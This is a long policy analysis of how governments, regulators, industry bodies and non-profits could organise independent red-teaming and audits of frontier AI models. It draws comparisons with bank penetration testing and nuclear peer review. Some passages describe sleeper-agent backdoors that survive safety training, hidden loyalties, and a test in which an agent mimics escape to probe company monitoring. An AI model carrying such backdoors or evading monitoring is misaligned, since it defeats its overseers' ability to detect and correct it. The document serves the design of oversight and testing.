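In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend expertise and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red-teaming exercises. The arrangement gives the institute access to the national laboratories' many nuclear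 weapons experts, since NIST has few of its own.

The TRAINS taskforce is the closest thing the United States has to a multi-agency AI red team, but it is federal rather than cross-sector. Although universities help run some of the national laboratories, no university, company or non-profit was a founding member in its own right. Little of the taskforce's work is public, so outsiders can't tell how often its members test a model together, or who decides when they disagree.

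### UK AISI and the joint international tests

The British government also founded its institute, UK AISI, in November 2023, within what is now its science and technology department. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It has no legal power to demand a model either, yet OpenAI gave it unusually deep access that year. Being foreign may have helped, since a British agency has little say over what an American company does at home, so the company has less to fear from showing it a weakness. A simpler explanation is that a well-staffed institute can do more useful work for the company.

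Both institutes joined an international network when it began in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. By mid-2025 the network had run three joint exercises. In the first, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, a larger group tested two models in ten languages. The third examined AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking skills.

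These exercises are useful mainly for improving methods. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they can find out why before a government relies on either score. The exercises are weaker evidence that many governments could share a red team, because anyone could download the models in the first two, so no company had to give ten governments access to an unreleased product. A company that trusts CAISI and UK AISI might well refuse eight more agencies, particularly if each wanted the right to publish. A government's access can also end with the exercise, as Kenya's could have.

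### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs agencies to negotiate voluntary access to models before release and prohibits mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq. Testing before release is therefore an aim of the president's policy and doesn't depend only on CAISI's own agreements. But the order doesn't give CAISI the power to require access, so a developer can still decline or offer less time than the testers need.

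A duty to submit a model for testing would not strictly be a licence, because the company could release the model regardless of what the testers found. An executive order binds federal agencies, not Congress, so Congress could still create such a duty. Illinois has already passed a law requiring outside audits. For a federal agency under this president, though, voluntary access is the only realistic option.

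In the same month, the government forced Anthropic to take down two models because of a jailbreak. Officials evidently could make a company withdraw a model, but they had no routine right to test one first. Companies could conclude that voluntarily showing government testers a flaw may expose them to consequences they cannot refuse.

### Four plans for something larger

In October 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise the president, published *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), which proposed a rapid response team sponsored by several agencies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wrote the memo *AI Red Teaming* (2024) for whoever won that year's presidential election. It proposes that independent red teams attack high-risk AI systems before federal agencies buy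 them.

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a joint office of the Defense and Commerce departments. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a much larger version of CAISI, which it calls CAISI+.

| Plan | Host | Who would do the work | Power over companies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team (2023) | A federally funded research centre, with Commerce leading the sponsors | The centre's staff, working with industry and universities | Voluntary commitments and incentives | No estimate; existing funds where possible |
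| Testing before purchase (2024) | A new national AI centre, with separate oversight for intelligence, defence and civilian agencies | Independent red-teamers from the public and private sectors | The threat of losing a federal sale | No estimate |
| AI Security Office | Defense and Commerce jointly | About 200 staff, with outside contractors doing some 80% of the work | Certification of models | $250 million for a pilot |
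| CAISI+ (2025) | Commerce | 80–150 technical staff, plus others | Voluntary agreements, with a study of stronger powers | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |

### The rapid response team

The advisory committee wanted one team to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities, test models and coordinate the response to threats. The team would handle open, restricted and classified work together. The committee preferred to host it at a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which a university, non-profit or company runs for the government under a long-term agreement.

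The committee's precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) of the 1980s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up CERT inside an existing FFRDC, the Software Engineering Institute, and CERT had basic capabilities within several months. The Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency later took over support for CERT's work, while the Defense Department remained the institute's sponsor. CERT is good evidence that the government can start a team quickly in an existing centre and that more than one department can support it.

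CERT is weaker evidence that an AI team would get access. People outside a software company can often find a flaw by studying a copy of the program, and CERT could then coordinate the repair. But a frontier developer keeps its model on its own machines. Without a right of access, the rapid response team would have depended on the same voluntary agreements as CAISI.

The government instead founded an institute inside NIST within weeks of the proposal, and a year later it added TRAINS to bring in the other agencies. Together they do some of what the committee wanted, but not in an FFRDC. In May 2026 *Converging Risks* was still suggesting an FFRDC for AI at the Commerce Department, so the department probably still lacked one.

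### Testing before the government buys

Under MITRE's proposal, an agency could not buy a high-risk AI system until an independent party had red-teamed it, and the testing would continue while the agency used the system. NIST would develop the standards. Intelligence agencies would report to the Director of National Intelligence, defence agencies to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and civilian agencies to a joint NIST and Commerce group. Agencies would publish their results where appropriate.

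The main attraction is that a president can impose conditions on federal purchases without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Companies that want the contract have a reason to cooperate. The memo describes a system with good test results as "safer" in the areas the team investigated, rather than simply safe.

A rule that covers only what the government buys would miss models that a developer uses only inside the company, which raise some of the most serious concerns. It would also miss free biological tools. An agency that badly wants a product may press for a quick and favourable test, so someone other than the purchasing office should choose the red team.

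MITRE runs several federally funded research and development centres and might expect some of the work, although it has no shareholders and the law bars it from lobbying. Its memo leaves out the cost, on the grounds that the administration already understands the need to fund AI security. The memo set an ambitious goal of having independent red teaming under way across federal agencies within six months. The administration that took office in January 2025 instead revoked the 2023 executive order, one of the foundations MITRE had cited for its plan. The memo also called for an information-sharing centre for AI, and officials were still discussing one in February 2026.

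### A $250 million exercise against sleeper agents

Miyazono uses "sleeper agent" to mean a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then does what a saboteur wanted. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to hide flaws in the code it wrote only under a subtle condition, such as the year being 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Miyazono argues that developers are too busy competing with each other to solve this problem, and that non-profits are too small. He thinks TrojAI, an existing intelligence research programme, has the right aim but is also too small, and too distant from the leading developers.

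His AI Security Office would pay some teams to attack and others to defend. The red teams would try to slip harmless but detectable material into training data and to break into developers' systems. The blue teams would try to catch the poisoned data and would advise developers on security. They would also be suited to searching for hidden loyalties, where someone has trained a model to secretly favour a person or group.

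He takes the format from Eligible Receiver 97, a military exercise that exposed weaknesses in both civilian and military networks and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command. The comparison is encouraging because the military acted on what the exercise found. But the Pentagon could order its own commands to take part, whereas an AI developer would have to agree to let someone try to steal its model. Private contractors who tried without the developer's permission could be breaking the law.

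The office would commit most of the money by day 60, signing 14 contracts of $10 million each with red and blue teams and three of $15 million each for secure computing, or $185 million in total. The main exercise would take place by day 150. An agency the size of CAISI in 2025 would need 25 years to spend $250 million, while the new office would have to recruit a director and sign all 17 contracts in two months. Spending that fast would probably favour established contractors over small groups with better ideas.

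This plan has the most mixed membership of the four. The possible red teams include the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, Microsoft, several security firms and people known online for breaking chatbots. The possible blue teams include METR, Apollo, national laboratories and safety staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A team with that range of skills would be formidable, but Microsoft develops its own AI and would be attacking its competitors' systems. The office would need to prevent firms from testing the systems of developers they compete with or invest in.

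Miyazono's office needed a signed agreement between the two departments. In its May 2026 recommendations, the Federation of American Scientists still considered it an open question where to house the government's testing capacity, and named the Defense Department as one option. This suggests that no joint office had settled the matter by then.

### CAISI+ and its price

CAISI+ would test models for dangerous skills, carry out research and warn the president in an emergency. Security staff, including red-teamers, would make up 25–35% of the workforce. The director would advise the president and the National Security Council directly, and could submit warnings to the president's daily intelligence briefing. The Federation of American Scientists says the centre could start by borrowing computers at the Energy Department's laboratories.

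The centre would need its own computers to hold model weights. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Protecting those chips is harder, because they would have to be kept in a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by hostile states. Researchers at the consultancy Gladstone AI believe that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough. Without such a facility, the centre could not safely hold a frontier model, which would severely limit its tests.

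At the proposed rates, the centre would spend between $490 million ($155 million plus five times $67 million) and about $1.05 billion over five years. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation, also over five years, so the government could build a serious testing centre for about what one company plans to spend on having itself tested.

The memo also aims to secure lasting funding by having Congress authorise the centre for five years. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would review its science. These checks would help because they come from outside the administration. But a director who advises the president every week may find it difficult to publish a result that embarrasses the president. The memo also focuses mostly on getting warnings to the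 White House and says little about what the public would learn.

The Federation of American Scientists hoped the centre would be fully operational by early 2027, but was still recommending it in May 2026, so the centre is almost certainly behind schedule.

### What *Converging Risks* recommends

*Converging Risks* argues that government officials need to be able to check AI companies' claims for themselves, because private firms have most of the expertise on frontier AI while the government has to handle a crisis and answer to the public. Its recommendations do not include a cross-sector red team. The Federation of American Scientists wrote the report after six roundtables and a series of briefings that involved more than 300 people. Its partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

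The report recommends strengthening the government through a larger CAISI, trusted arrangements for access to models, and a reserve of outside experts who already have security clearances and contracts when a crisis begins. It also recommends independent review of high-risk uses of AI, but leaves open who should validate the results of government tests. It lists seven places where the government could base its expertise, including CAISI+, the Energy Department and a research centre at Commerce, and allows for a combination of them.

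Its own evidence arguably supports a more permanent mixed team. At a roundtable in February 2026, participants observed that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). At another roundtable, on biology, one participant pointed out that the research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022 (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, 2026). People who meet only in emergencies are unlikely to fix either problem. A reserve of experts would cost less than a standing team, but its members would have to learn how the model and the company worked after they arrived.

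### What a team gains and loses with a government host

Access to classified knowledge is the strongest reason to put a red team in government. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on safeguards to stop its models from helping with nuclear weapons. A university team couldn't have done this alone. Participants in the biology roundtable suggested publishing general findings and sending sensitive details through protected channels, which a government host could do more easily than a university.

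A government host can also reduce testers' legal risk. A private researcher who extracts nuclear secrets from a model may be committing a crime, but cleared staff in a national laboratory are allowed to handle such material and have a secure place to store it.

A government team could be given the power to compel evidence, but CAISI has no such power. The Federation of American Scientists wants the White House to study whether existing emergency and defence production laws could provide it. The Federation also raises the idea of subpoenas like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which is an attractive model because it investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. An AI team set up the same way could demand evidence without deciding the punishment, although a regulator could still read its report.

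The most serious drawback of government involvement is political direction. NIST reportedly withheld several AI documents, without being ordered to, because it feared clashing with an incoming administration. The host can also be a customer in a dispute with the developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the company's safeguards, an episode the Federation of American Scientists describes as a lesson for everyone involved in AI and nuclear weapons. A developer in such a dispute would have good reason to refuse a red team led by the Defense Department.

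Federal pay is another problem. Miyazono's plan would cap the director's salary at a level that was about $225,000 in 2025, while METR has advertised jobs at up to $503,000. CAISI+ would use special hiring powers and retention bonuses, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Some people will accept less money for work that only the government can offer. But many of the best candidates can't take the job at any salary, because they aren't American citizens and so can't get a clearance. Academics who can get one may still turn it down if they would need permission to publish.

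### Whether a research centre or a board makes the team independent

An FFRDC solves several of these problems. Its staff are not civil servants, so it can usually pay more and hire faster. Under federal rules, it is expected to avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, which should make developers more willing to share trade secrets. It could employ foreign researchers on open work and keep a smaller group with security clearances for the rest. The advisory committee was right that an FFRDC suits a mixed team better than an ordinary government office does.

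But an FFRDC still depends on its sponsor. The sponsoring agency approves its work and decides, at least every five years, whether to renew the agreement. A centre that gets most of its income from one department has reason to avoid offending it, just as a small evaluator does with its largest client. This dependence matters most when a red team tests something the sponsor has bought or built, because the sponsor is then effectively the party being tested.

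Adding sponsoring agencies can reduce the number of tests that are blocked, depending on how the agencies make decisions. Suppose three agencies sponsor a team and each would independently object to one proposed test in ten. If every agency has a veto, the team loses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27% of its tests, compared with 10% under a single sponsor. If the majority decides, it loses about 3%. If any one agency can authorise a test, it loses 0.1%.

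The three-member committee overseeing Miyazono's office would decide on budget changes and new projects by majority vote. Its members would be the deputy defence secretary, a deputy national security adviser and the director of NIST. Defence and the White House could outvote NIST, so a test that interested only civilians might never start. Letting any one member authorise a test, within a fixed share of the budget, would protect such work better.

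These calculations assume that the agencies decide independently. If the White House objects to a test, all three are likely to object, and the voting rule makes no difference. A multi-agency board can therefore stop one department from suppressing a subject, but it can't protect the team from the president, who oversees every department on it. A sponsor outside the executive branch, such as a group of universities with its own funding and the right to publish unclassified results, would protect the team's independence more than a fourth department would.

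## Accredited private teams and bodies owned by the industry

A government that doesn't run its own red team can still accredit private ones and oversee their tests, as British financial regulators have done since 2014. Companies can set up their own body to inspect them, as the American nuclear industry did in 1979, and non-profits can write standards on their own. AI has no complete version of any of these arrangements, although lawmakers in several places have begun writing rules for private auditors.

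### How British regulators get banks attacked

CBEST is a British scheme in which private red teams attack the live systems of banks, insurers and the companies that run financial markets. The Bank of England oversees it with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator usually tells a firm that its turn has come, though a firm can also volunteer, and a regulator can ask for a test after an incident. The test then has four phases:

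1. **Initiation (about 6 weeks).** The regulator picks the services whose failure would do the most harm. The firm lists the systems behind them, and the two agree on what the attackers will try to do. The firm then hires one company for threat intelligence and one for the attack.
2. **Threat intelligence (about 10 weeks).** The intelligence company works out who might plausibly attack the firm and what they could learn about it, and turns this into scenarios.
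3. **Penetration testing (about 14 weeks).** The red team carries out the scenarios on systems that the firm is using for real business.
4. **Closure (about 4 weeks).** The firm completes a plan for repairs, and the regulator supervises them.

The phases add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average test at 9 to 12 months. Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test, so the firm's defenders react as they would to a real attack. The control group can stop the test if it might cause damage. The red team also needs the firm's written permission, because without it the team could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

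Under CBEST, the firm chooses and pays its own testers, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat, but two safeguards limit the damage. The firm can hire only companies that the Bank of England has accredited, and standard contract clauses let the regulator ask for every draft, so it can see whether a finding was removed before the final report. In the earlier inequality, a softer report can still win repeat business (B), but the tester is more likely to be caught (q) and could lose its accreditation (C). Nobody has run an experiment testing whether this works as well as taking the choice away from the firm.

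CBEST also requires firms to remove personal information and technical details, such as network addresses, from their reports before sending them to the regulator. The regulator can still judge how serious the weaknesses are, but someone who broke into its files would not find instructions for attacking the firms.

The regulators publish general lessons each year. Linklaters' *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) reports that they began with the 2023 findings and had previously shared results only with the firms that took part. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests in which the red teams used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were mundane, such as unpatched software, staff passwords kept in spreadsheets, and some help desks that barely checked who was calling.

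These results show that skilled outsiders can still break into wealthy, closely regulated institutions. They are weaker evidence that CBEST has made banks safer, because the regulators do not compare tested firms with untested ones. Tests were still finding basic weaknesses after more than a decade, so publishing general lessons is evidently not enough to make firms act on them. The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings could be accurate, since a firm can have good intelligence and poor defences, but the 469 successful tactics give some reason to doubt self-assessment.

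### The European version

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in 2018. As in Britain, the bank being tested hires the testers, only a small group inside it knows about the attack, and a public authority oversees the test. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together so that the defenders learn what they missed.

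TIBER-EU began as a framework that countries could choose to adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the financial institutions that authorities select to undergo this kind of test, normally every three years. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other institutions can use their own staff but must use outside testers for at least every third test.

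The authority confirms in writing that a test met the requirements, which lets regulators in other countries accept that test instead of ordering another. An AI developer that sells its model in dozens of countries would probably accept one demanding test more readily than a dozen different ones.

### What would change if the target were an AI company

Like a bank, an AI company has something valuable to steal, the model's weights, and staff who are supposed to notice intruders. An accredited team could try to steal the weights, or release an agent that behaves as if it were escaping and see whether the company's monitoring catches it. As in CBEST, the monitoring staff wouldn't know about the test. Such a test might have exposed the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, although the red team would have needed to think of that kind of attack.

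Testing the model itself this way is harder. A bank and its regulator can agree that nobody should be able to halt payments, and they can see whether the red team managed to halt them. But experts still disagree about when a model's advice on pathogens becomes dangerous. Private intelligence companies know a lot about criminals who attack banks, but they can't draw on classified knowledge of weapons programmes.

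A developer may replace a model before a test lasting 9 to 12 months ends. The scheme would therefore need to test the company's defences periodically and leave individual models to a faster team. It would also need more testers. The Bank of England could draw on an established security profession with its own examinations, but no examination can yet show that someone is good at finding dangerous biological knowledge in a language model.

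The largest difference between banking and AI is the regulator's power. A bank needs permission to operate and cannot easily refuse a test, whereas an American AI developer needs no licence. Without a regulator that can require tests, a company could use accreditation to identify competent testers but would not have to let them in.

### What the AI laws require

Most of the new American laws concern audits of a company's procedures. The European rules come closer to requiring a red team.

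| Measure | Status | Main duty | Does it require red teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The state sets criteria for verification organisations by 1 January 2028 | No, and no developer has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Only registered auditors may carry out covered audits from 1 January 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 | No, only an audit of compliance and internal controls |
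| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties began August 2025; the code is voluntary | Developers of the most capable models test them adversarially; the code adds outside evaluators | Yes, but the developer can do it unless it has signed the code |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee in mid-September | Annual independent audits and review by licensed verifiers | Not necessarily; verifiers could choose their methods |

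### California's voluntary verifiers

SB 813 creates a public label for good auditors, "independent verification organization". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can gain and lose that status. Applicants must show that they have the expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. They can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

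The law also explicitly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A company might do so anyway, because a court hearing a claim about harm from its model can consider an audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This incentive is modest and may appeal most to companies that expect to do well in an audit.

The version of SB 813 before legislators in July was more ambitious than the law as signed. It would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). GovBuddy's summary still describes that commission, but the signed law gives the work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Universities and non-profits can apply for designation too, so a cross-sector team could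 eventually receive it, though the team would still have to persuade a developer to give it access.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules on independence:

- An auditor can't assess its own work or have an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.
- Nobody can seek or negotiate a job with the company while auditing it.
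- People who had a material role in the subject of the audit as employees must wait 12 months before auditing it.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can start job talks with the company right after signing the report. But auditors must describe any important gaps in their access, which would help readers judge an optimistic report.

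Registration is easier than accreditation. An auditor describes its services and procedures and pays a fee, and the state publishes a notice that it doesn't endorse anyone on the list. Whether red teams will have to register is unclear. The law covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably excludes a team that only looks for jailbreaks, but it might include one that checks whether a legally required safeguard works. The agency could settle this in its regulations before 2029.

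### Illinois audits the company's promises

Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Illinois law and assesses its internal controls for meeting them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

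The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, though neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make the auditor read them on site and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

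Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the larger fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and the leading developers' revenue is far higher. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

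How much the audit can find depends on what those rules require. Under the Senate's version, each large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often reserved the right to act "as appropriate", which leaves an auditor little to check. Most frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, which open-ended red teaming is meant to find.

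Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments rather than conduct, so the low scores don't show that the companies behave badly. The criteria also come from industries with decades of experience, and companies have since revised their frameworks. Even so, the vagueness was partly a choice, because a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

This suggests that the Illinois law could help get red teams into companies if the companies made specific promises in their frameworks. If a company promises that an independent red team will have 20 working days with each major model before release, an auditor can check the dates and report a breach. The auditor can hardly object to a lack of outside testing if the company promised it only "where feasible". Legislators could require companies to make the specific promise. Until they do, customers and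 investors could ask for it.

### Europe's outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which they can do themselves. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

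The second exception could matter a great deal because few teams can test for some dangers. A company could honestly report that every qualified biology team was busy. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment, but the model could still go on sale.

The code also covers research after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, about half the usual wait in computer security. These terms are better than what most American researchers have. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025.

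The Act gives the European Commission more power than any American tester has. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the company's documents are inadequate or to investigate a large-scale risk. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the highest fine in Illinois. A mixed team of academics and private red-teamers could be appointed this way without the company's invitation, though the Commission would decide what the team tested.

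### The FRONTIER Act's licensed competitors

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to have annual independent audits and publish a redacted report within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Audits would begin a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first qualified. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has backed the audit requirement.

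Fathom, the non-profit that was the source of California's SB 813, promotes a model in which the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026) argues that competition lets testing methods improve faster than legislators could rewrite a statute. The bill would set one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without prescribing methods.

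Fathom is right that a law shouldn't fix today's tests in place. But verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid for their ratings. Revoking licences corrects this only if the government can detect bad work. It soon can when a verifier misses frequent small failures, but a verifier that misses a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe will probably look competent for years. The government could judge verifiers sooner by having a second team repeat some of their tests.

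Timing is also a problem for any law that tells auditors to follow accepted standards. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. A start date of 2028 leaves time to write the standards, but only if someone takes on the work.

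The bill may also replace the state laws before their audits begin. It would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September the bill's author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The bill would still need to pass the Senate.

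### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced engineers on loan from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead.

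INPO rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and gives its report to the company's chief executive, but does not publish the ratings. Staff can therefore be frank with INPO's reviewers, and companies can share embarrassing mistakes without publicity. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC, the nuclear regulator, withhold INPO reports from an advocacy group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

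The companies have several reasons to listen to INPO. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Chief executives also learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, and none of them wants to have the worst plant. If INPO's advice fails, the NRC can shut down a reactor.

INPO needed that last threat at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant's management for years to little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. While the reactors were shut, INPO wrote to the owner's directors about how poorly management had responded. The letter evidently had a powerful effect, as the company's two top executives soon left.

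Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

### Why AI companies might not obey each other

Nuclear companies police each other because a serious accident at one plant could close them all. Suppose there are six companies, and an accident at one would cost each of them $1 billion. If one company could lower its chance of an accident by one percentage point for $30 million, it would save itself only $10 million on average (1% of $1 billion), so it has no financial reason to spend the money. But the six companies together would save $60 million, so the other five have good reason to insist that it does.

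If the rivals would instead pick up some of the unlucky company's customers, they might lose only $200 million each. The total loss would then fall to $2 billion, and the safety measure would save the group $20 million. That is less than the measure costs, so nobody would insist on it. Neither calculation includes the public's losses, so an industry body can reasonably supplement a regulator but shouldn't replace one.

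AI developers may be closer to the second case. In 1979 most American electricity companies had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so a company could let its engineers help a neighbouring plant without losing sales. AI companies compete for the same users and researchers. A disaster at one might bring regulation on all of them, but an ordinary scandal would probably send that company's customers to its rivals. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted a similar difficulty when it recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies also compete and guard their technology.

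The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the nearest thing AI has to INPO. Six companies use it to warn each other about flaws and threats, and it also publishes technical guidance. Unlike INPO, it does not send teams into its members' offices or rate the members. No insurer requires a developer to belong, and a member that ignored the Forum's guidance would face little more than disapproval.

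The Forum could add inspections if its members wanted them. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that rivals could test each other's public models, though an inspector from a rival would see far more during a visit. The Forum could instead employ permanent inspectors or borrow people from companies that don't build frontier models. Either option would protect trade secrets, but the inspectors would not be people who do the same job at their own companies, which is part of what makes INPO work.

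Members would also need a reason to accept a bad rating. Insurers could supply one, at least for losses within the policy limit. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a developer that failed an inspection, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Forum members that sell their own AI products, so a refusal could look like an attempt to shut out a competitor. A government could apply pressure more credibly by buying AI only from companies in good standing, provided it could see the ratings.

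An industry body is therefore promising as a way to share warnings and practical knowledge, but much less promising as an independent red team. It could free testers from any single developer's control, but the developers together would still control it. If all six followed the same dangerous practice, the testers might come to see that practice as normal.

### Non-profits that write the rules

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on how outsiders should audit frontier developers. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. AVERI does some testing itself, as in the trial on Google's Gemini model, but its main contribution so far has been to design how the auditing profession, which barely exists yet, should work.

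In that design, private auditors examine companies, and other bodies examine the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, so a team accredited in biology wouldn't automatically be accredited in cybersecurity. Auditors that lacked a skill could subcontract or form a consortium. This is probably the easiest way to assemble a cross-sector team, because a university laboratory, a security firm and a non-profit could share one assessment while keeping their own staff.

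They also want an auditor's conclusions to expire when the model changes. If a company changed a model a week after an auditor approved its safeguards, the approval would lapse automatically until someone had checked the new version. An annual audit alone isn't enough for this, because a developer may release several models between audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline them. Its money comes from compulsory fees rather than voluntary payments by the firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its standards.

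Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review that was published in January 2002, a month after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. Deloitte may have followed the procedure correctly, but firms that depend on the same clients can easily agree on standards that are too low.

The same concern applies to the AI EvaluatorForum, because its members are evaluators who write rules for their own field. They know better than most legislators what goes wrong in practice, but the Forum has no formal power over AI companies.

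The members do have some bargaining power, because there are so few good evaluators that a developer would struggle to replace all of them if they refused to work without an agreed minimum of time and access. Competition lawyers might object, since an agreement among suppliers to turn a customer away can look like a boycott. A government could avoid the problem by writing the minimum into law or into its purchasing rules. The non-profits' standard would then bind companies that had never agreed to it.

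Illinois has told developers to hire competent auditors before anyone has agreed what a competent frontier AI audit involves, so such standards are needed. If AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum publish usable ones before 2028, auditors will probably adopt them. Otherwise, large accounting firms may adapt their existing checklists, which would suit an audit of paperwork better than a search for unknown failures.

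| | Accredited private teams | Body owned by the industry | Non-profits that set standards or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deep if a regulator can insist, as with banks; otherwise by invitation | Potentially very deep, since members are admitting their own body, but rivals fear for their secrets | By agreement with each company |
| Secrecy | The regulator sees the findings and the public gets general lessons or a redacted report | Very strong, so outsiders learn almost nothing | More open, subject to each company's redactions |
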